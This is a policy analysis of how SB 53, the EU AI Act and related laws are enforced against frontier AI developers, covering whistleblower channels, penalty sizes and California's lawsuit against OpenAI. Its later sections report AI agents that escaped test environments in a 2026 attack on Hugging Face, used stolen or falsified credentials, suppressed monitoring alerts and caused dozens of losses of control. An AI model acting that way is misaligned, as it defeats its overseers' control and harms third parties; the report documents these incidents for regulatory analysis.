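An employee who knows about an incident can report it even if the company has no duty to. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. If an employee shows that they were punished partly because of such a report, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. These protections don't cover an engineer with other duties who finds a problem by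 chance, although California's general whistleblower law may apply.

Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. They must also share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses.

OpenAI had much of this before the law. OpenAI (2026) dates its anonymous Integrity Line to April 2024, and the company published its whistleblowing policy that October, after a controversy over agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a nonprofit, reported that no other frontier developer had published its policy. In a Future of Life Institute survey late that year, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic both said they had unpublished policies. Anthropic had also publicly identified three channels for staff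 to raise safety concerns, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

On January 12, 2026, eleven days after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI replaced its three-page Raising Concerns Policy with a 13-page version. The table draws on AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and the policy itself.

| Requirement in SB 53 | OpenAI before 2026 | OpenAI's policy of January 2026 |
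|---|---|---|
| Anonymous internal channel | Yes, since April 2024 | Yes |
| Ban on retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom to report to authorities | Yes | Yes, naming SB 53 and the attorney general's hotline |
| Monthly updates | No commitment | An update within 30 days for misconduct; no interim updates promised for AI safety concerns |
| Quarterly reports to officers and directors | No commitment | No commitment |
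| Regular notice to staff of their rights under the law | Law not yet in force | No commitment |

AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do the missing things without mentioning them in this document. The reference to SB 53 and the hotline is clearly a result of the law. The rest is harder to attribute, because AIWI had also sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the old policy, which OpenAI said it was already revising.

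OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats safety concerns differently from misconduct. If an employee alleges that someone broke a law or company policy, the policy promises an acknowledgement within two business days and an investigation. An "AI Safety Concern", such as inadequate protection against a known risk, leads to a review that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The review is meant to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and the employee is told when it is over. SB 53 requires monthly updates on good-faith reports of serious danger as well as on reports of lawbreaking, so the review procedure, as written, falls short of the law if OpenAI uses it for reports of serious danger.

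Other developers have published less. By late January 2026 Anthropic had released a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but AIWI found nothing public from xAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. They may still have complied, because SB 53 requires a channel and a notice to staff but not a public policy. The law could have changed more at these companies than at OpenAI without outsiders knowing. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, so at least some developers expected the protections to matter.

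Nobody outside the companies and the state government knows how often employees have used these channels. The attorney general must begin publishing anonymised annual information about employees' reports in 2027. OpenAI created another route for its staff after the wiki incident. Under its disclosure procedure of September 2026, any employee can flag a suspected case of misaligned behaviour for review, and can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues decide against publishing it. This goes further than SB 53 because a successful report ends in public disclosure.

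## Enforcement, penalties and delay

California's attorney general has been able to sue large developers for breaking SB 53 since the law took effect on January 1, 2026. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for the largest models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers or compel them to answer questions until August 2, 2026. If penalties matter more to developers than the duties themselves, their conduct should differ before and after that date.

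### When authorities could act

| Duties | In force from | Penalties possible from | First known use of the law's powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, newer models | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2026 | Information requests on August 24, 2026 |
| AI Act, models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2027 | Not yet due |
| SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | None publicly known |
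| RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Not yet in force |
| SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | The same dates | Not yet in force |

The extra time for older models matters little in practice, because the leading developers replace their best models within months and each new model has to comply from its release. The three models that Epoch AI listed above the American threshold all came out before August 2025, so any that their developers offered in the EU have until August 2027 to comply.

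The year without penalties matters more. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that information requests and access to models would "become mandatory" in August 2026, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. Until then the AI Office relied on cooperation, and Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, calls its supervision in that period "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He infers from those requests that the Office expected companies to have used the year to check which duties applied to them, draft their documentation, and either sign the Code of Practice or find another way to comply.

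### What a violation costs

SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue (its current rate of sales, projected over a year) at about $50 billion in late November 2026. A year has 525,600 minutes, so

$50 billion ÷ 525,600 ≈ $95,000 per minute,

and the maximum penalty for one violation equals about ten and a half minutes of revenue. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. At the same rate, that would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue. The actual maximum would be somewhat lower for a fast-growing company, because the fine depends on sales in the previous financial year.

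Fortune (2026) noted that SB 53 penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending on how severe a violation was and how long it lasted. But even three maximum penalties, one for each release in The Midas Project's September complaint, would equal about half an hour of OpenAI's revenue. A fixed cap is much harder on smaller companies. For a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the $1 million maximum is more than 17 hours of revenue.

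Whether a fine deters a company depends on what compliance would cost. Suppose that a developer with $50 billion in revenue must delay a model by a week to finish a test its framework promises, and that the delay costs 1% of that week's revenue, or about $9.6 million. Skipping the test and paying California's maximum penalty would be cheaper, even if the company were certain to be caught. Under the AI Act, skipping the test would be a bad bet if the chance of the maximum fine exceeded

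$9.6 million ÷ $1.5 billion = 0.64%.

The 1% figure is illustrative. If the delay cost a tenth as much, California's maximum penalty would roughly equal that cost, but only for a company that was certain to be penalized.

### Detection, reputation and investors

A company considering these sums would also consider how likely officials are to discover a violation and prove it. In California that chance looks low. SB 53 provides for no auditors, and developers' reports to OES are confidential. The two known public complaints under the law came from The Midas Project, which compared published documents with each other. After the first, in February 2026, the attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public action on that complaint had followed by early December.

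Developers themselves may also miss some violations. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. If the monitoring system misses something, investigators may have no record of it.

The AI Office has stronger powers but few people. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Office sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies, so it has little more than one safety specialist for each. It also enforces rules for some AI products, including those that a developer builds on its own model (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). In July 2026 Virkkunen said the EU would seek more capacity to evaluate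 models, aiming to have it working by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). So the Office gained the right to demand access to models before it had much capacity to test them. It has partly made up for this by opening the channels Mätzler describes for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

Reputation probably deters the largest developers more than SB 53's fines do. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that breaking such an undemanding law would be "especially embarrassing". OpenAI publicly defended itself against both complaints, although the possible penalty was trivial for a company its size. Business customers also have reason to care whether a developer follows its safety rules, since they may give its agents access to their own systems.

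Investors could lose more from orders than from fines. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and a California court can order a company to change its practices. A developer with $50 billion in annual sales would lose about $137 million for each day that all sales stopped. SB 53 exposes developers to much smaller losses, and it isn't publicly known whether investors have pressed any developer about the law.

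### Penalties for rules a company writes itself

Johnston told Fortune that SB 53 requires a company, at minimum, to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and change it as needed. A company that has to follow rules it wrote itself can reduce its legal risk by writing vaguer ones. Suppose two companies skip the same biological-weapons test before a release. One had promised to run that test on every new model, and the other had promised "appropriate evaluations". Only the first has clearly broken its framework, although both took the same safety risk. OpenAI's defence in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex similarly depended on its framework's wording being ambiguous.

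The fine alone is too small to make a large developer comply, so it also gives the developer little reason to rewrite its framework to avoid being fined. Bad publicity and other lawsuits are stronger incentives. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's Attorney General alleged that the company had "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and had misled the public about its monitoring and its secure test environments. A precise public promise can therefore become evidence in a much larger case than one under SB 53.

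Some rules discourage vague frameworks. The European Code calls for measurable thresholds, and from 2028 the Illinois audits will also cover developers' internal controls, which are harder to disguise with a vague framework.

### The first enforcement actions

| Action | Date in 2026 | Legal basis | Depends on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office requests information from more than 30 companies | August 24 | AI Act | Partly |
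| California subpoenas OpenAI, then sues it | September 30 and November 16 | Unfair-competition and public-nuisance law | No |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | October 14 | Federal consumer protection | No |
| A nonprofit sues OpenAI | By October | California's computer crime law | No |

The last two entries come from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reports. All four actions followed the summer's escapes by AI agents, and only the European one used a law with a compute threshold.

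### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, apparently without relying on SB 53. The complaint's caption and introduction do not mention the law, and a summary on the forum LessWrong lists the grounds as public nuisance, deceptive acts and unfair acts (Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*).

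The Unfair Competition Law also prohibits "unlawful" practices, so the state could have used it to add a breach of SB 53. Bonta may have had good reasons to leave it out. OES had already said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and OpenAI's legal framework covers internal use only "in some cases". The general laws also fit the alleged deception better. Vinyas notes that the alleged deceptive acts include the agents' use of stolen or falsified credentials. Under SB 53's incident rules, deception counts only if a model deceives its own developer.

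California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That is $5,000 for both, or about three seconds of OpenAI's revenue. But the total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations:

| If the court counted | Penalty for both defendants |
|---|---|
| Each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack | $3.5 million |
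| A million misled customers | $5 billion |

These are illustrations, since the court has not yet decided how to count. The state also wants OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, surrender any profits from them and return improperly obtained money. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models could cover conduct that SB 53 leaves to the company.

OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its framework for identifying misaligned behaviour (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

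The case could discourage voluntary openness. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A competitor that published neither would have given the state less evidence. But withholding information is also risky. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to the state, so the investigation turned up at least 53 more.

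### The AI Office's requests

The AI Office sent information requests 22 days after gaining its powers. They went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and how the companies train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Mätzler, developers of models classed as posing systemic risk received additional questions about the four duties for the largest models. Virkkunen said the subjects included security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office also asked whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

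To answer that question, somebody at the company has to find out how well its test environments work, which goes well beyond checking whether the company has a framework. A false answer carries legal risk. The 2023 federal survey could have improved practice in the same way, but the AI Office can follow up by demanding access to the model, and it sent its questions just after several test environments had failed.

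OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Office documents about their incidents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not fined either company or announced a finding that either broke the Act.

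### Whether the AI Act reaches models in testing

A European case would have to overcome a serious objection, which is that the AI Act may not apply to models a company is still testing. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, sets out the argument from three definitions:

- A general-purpose AI model, as the Act defines it, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.
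- A provider is a company that places such a model on the market under its own name.
- Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use.

Together, these definitions suggest that a company has no obligations under the Act for a model it has not released. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He added that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and that treating an escape as putting an agent into service would be "a bit of a stretch".

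The Commission accepts part of this. An official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny, citing the same report, notes that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the incident affected customers in the EU. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested a different argument, that the escapes could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

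Scannell's reading is harder to defend for models that a company uses in its own work than for models under test. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover some models that developers never release to the public. She notes that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. If such a model writes a company's code or runs its experiments, it is doing commercially valuable work and is harder to call a prototype.

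Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. As Virkkunen said that month, the Act requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models before placing them on the EU market. The Commission could therefore argue that OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol was inadequate without claiming any power over the unreleased model. OpenAI could answer that its agents ran on experimental versions, which is also how California describes them.

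The law's added effect depends heavily on which reading prevails. If Scannell is right, European law applies to a developer's safety practice mainly when the developer prepares a model for sale, and the most serious known incidents of 2026 happened before that stage. If the official's reading prevails, a developer would have a strong reason to contain its models, but the Commission could act only after containment had failed. Requiring developers to show that a test environment is secure before they use it would be clearer than either reading.

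SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The Huxiu commentary notes that the Illinois law also names development as a trigger. But both states attach their main disclosure duties to deployment. They influence earlier work only indirectly, through internal risk assessments and, in Illinois, audits.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

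Developers also had to consider whether the state laws would last. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding many state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 remained in force throughout 2026.

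Companies prepared documents for SB 53 even though the law might be overridden. Anthropic published its compliance framework eight days after Trump's order, and xAI retitled its framework 19 days after the order. But these documents cost little to produce. A company unsure whether the law would survive had more reason to delay expensive changes, such as new testing teams or monitoring systems that only California required. European duties would have continued anyway, so the uncertainty mattered most for processes that European law did not also require.

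Some people who favor regulating AI also want a national law. Ro Khanna was one of eight California members of Congress who urged Newsom to veto SB 1047. After the Hugging Face attack, he told Mission Local that federal regulation was still the better approach. He wants a federal AI safety institute to regulate reinforcement learning. OpenAI also wants national rules, and wants them to override state ones.

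A federal minimum standard would leave Illinois free to require audits. If Congress instead copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, that law would probably end Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit started in 2028. Leading developers would then keep duties they largely meet already, but would no longer face the only state requirement for regular outside checks.

### Unsettled questions in California

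California officials and legislators were still working out how to apply SB 53 in late 2026. In August, more than seven months after the law took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the responsible committee, said compliance was still "unclear". She did not allege that companies were breaking the law, but if she couldn't tell whether they were complying, they had little reason to think that anyone was checking closely.

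Mission Local reports that she also called it "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when it passed. If she meant the compute threshold, Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 and other models contradict her. The disagreement would matter in court, because the state must show that a developer trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and only the developer has complete training records. OpenAI and Anthropic have made the state's task easier by identifying their SB 53 frameworks, which comes close to conceding that the law covers them.

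*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, aims to guide California through these decisions. It lists open questions, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. These basic questions were still open after the law had applied for ten months. An attorney general can hardly accuse a company of giving too little detail in its framework before the state has decided how much is needed.

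The report judges SB 53 by whether it generates evidence for future policy, rather than by whether it made developers safer. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose their reasons, and the government verifies their claims. The law could therefore succeed even if no developer changed a test. So far, though, California has relied much more on trust than on verification. Singer and colleagues call the law "a critical first step" and say the state must strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it learns of serious incidents.

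One of the report's writers now works at OES, another is at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has since joined OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the law. These moves show how few people have the expertise to enforce these laws or help companies comply with them, but they don't discredit the report's analysis.

### Conduct once penalties became possible

Developers published several documents close to the legal dates, but most of the larger changes in their conduct have another likely cause.

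| Date | Legal change | Developers' conduct near that date | Another likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | EU duties begin without fines | xAI finishes its framework 18 days later | Its overdue Seoul pledge |
| January 1, 2026 | SB 53 begins with penalties | Anthropic and xAI publish documents in the preceding two weeks; OpenAI expands its whistleblowing policy 11 days later | Outside criticism of OpenAI's old policy |
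| August 2, 2026 | EU fines become possible | OpenAI publishes its legal framework 66 days earlier; xAI revises its framework 33 days earlier; OpenAI tightens internal controls within days | The Hugging Face attack, for the controls |

More developers appeared to respond to the dates with penalties attached than to the date without them. This does not establish that companies respond more to enforcement than to duties, because the comparison is biased by different disclosure rules. SB 53 requires public frameworks, while signatories of the European Code send theirs to the AI Office, so a company could have done a great deal for the Office in August 2025 without publishing anything.

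The Hugging Face attack makes it hard to tell whether fines changed OpenAI's conduct in August 2026. That month should have been the best test of their effect, because penalties were introduced while the duties stayed the same, but OpenAI attributed the month's delays to the attack and to its models' cyber capability. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would be a better test because they signed the same Code and had no comparable public crisis. None of them is publicly known to have changed its testing or delayed a model because fines had become possible.

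Enforcement powers made the clearest difference to what officials could find out, through the AI Office's formal requests and California's subpoenas under other laws.

Early leniency seems to have given developers time to write procedures, but also to delay using or completing them. OpenAI had written procedures for oversight, review and incident response by May 2026, before the Commission could fine it, and may have done so during the grace year. But according to The Midas Project, OpenAI's reports on its next three releases omitted the risk tiers from the document containing those procedures. In March 2026, Anthropic's framework still described some of its processes for models used internally as "in development", seven months after the European duties began and two months after California could begin imposing penalties.

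OpenAI's response to the first complaint is stronger evidence of delay. In February 2026 the company promised to clarify the disputed wording on misalignment safeguards. It was still preparing the new version in August, although the change only required rewriting one row of a table.
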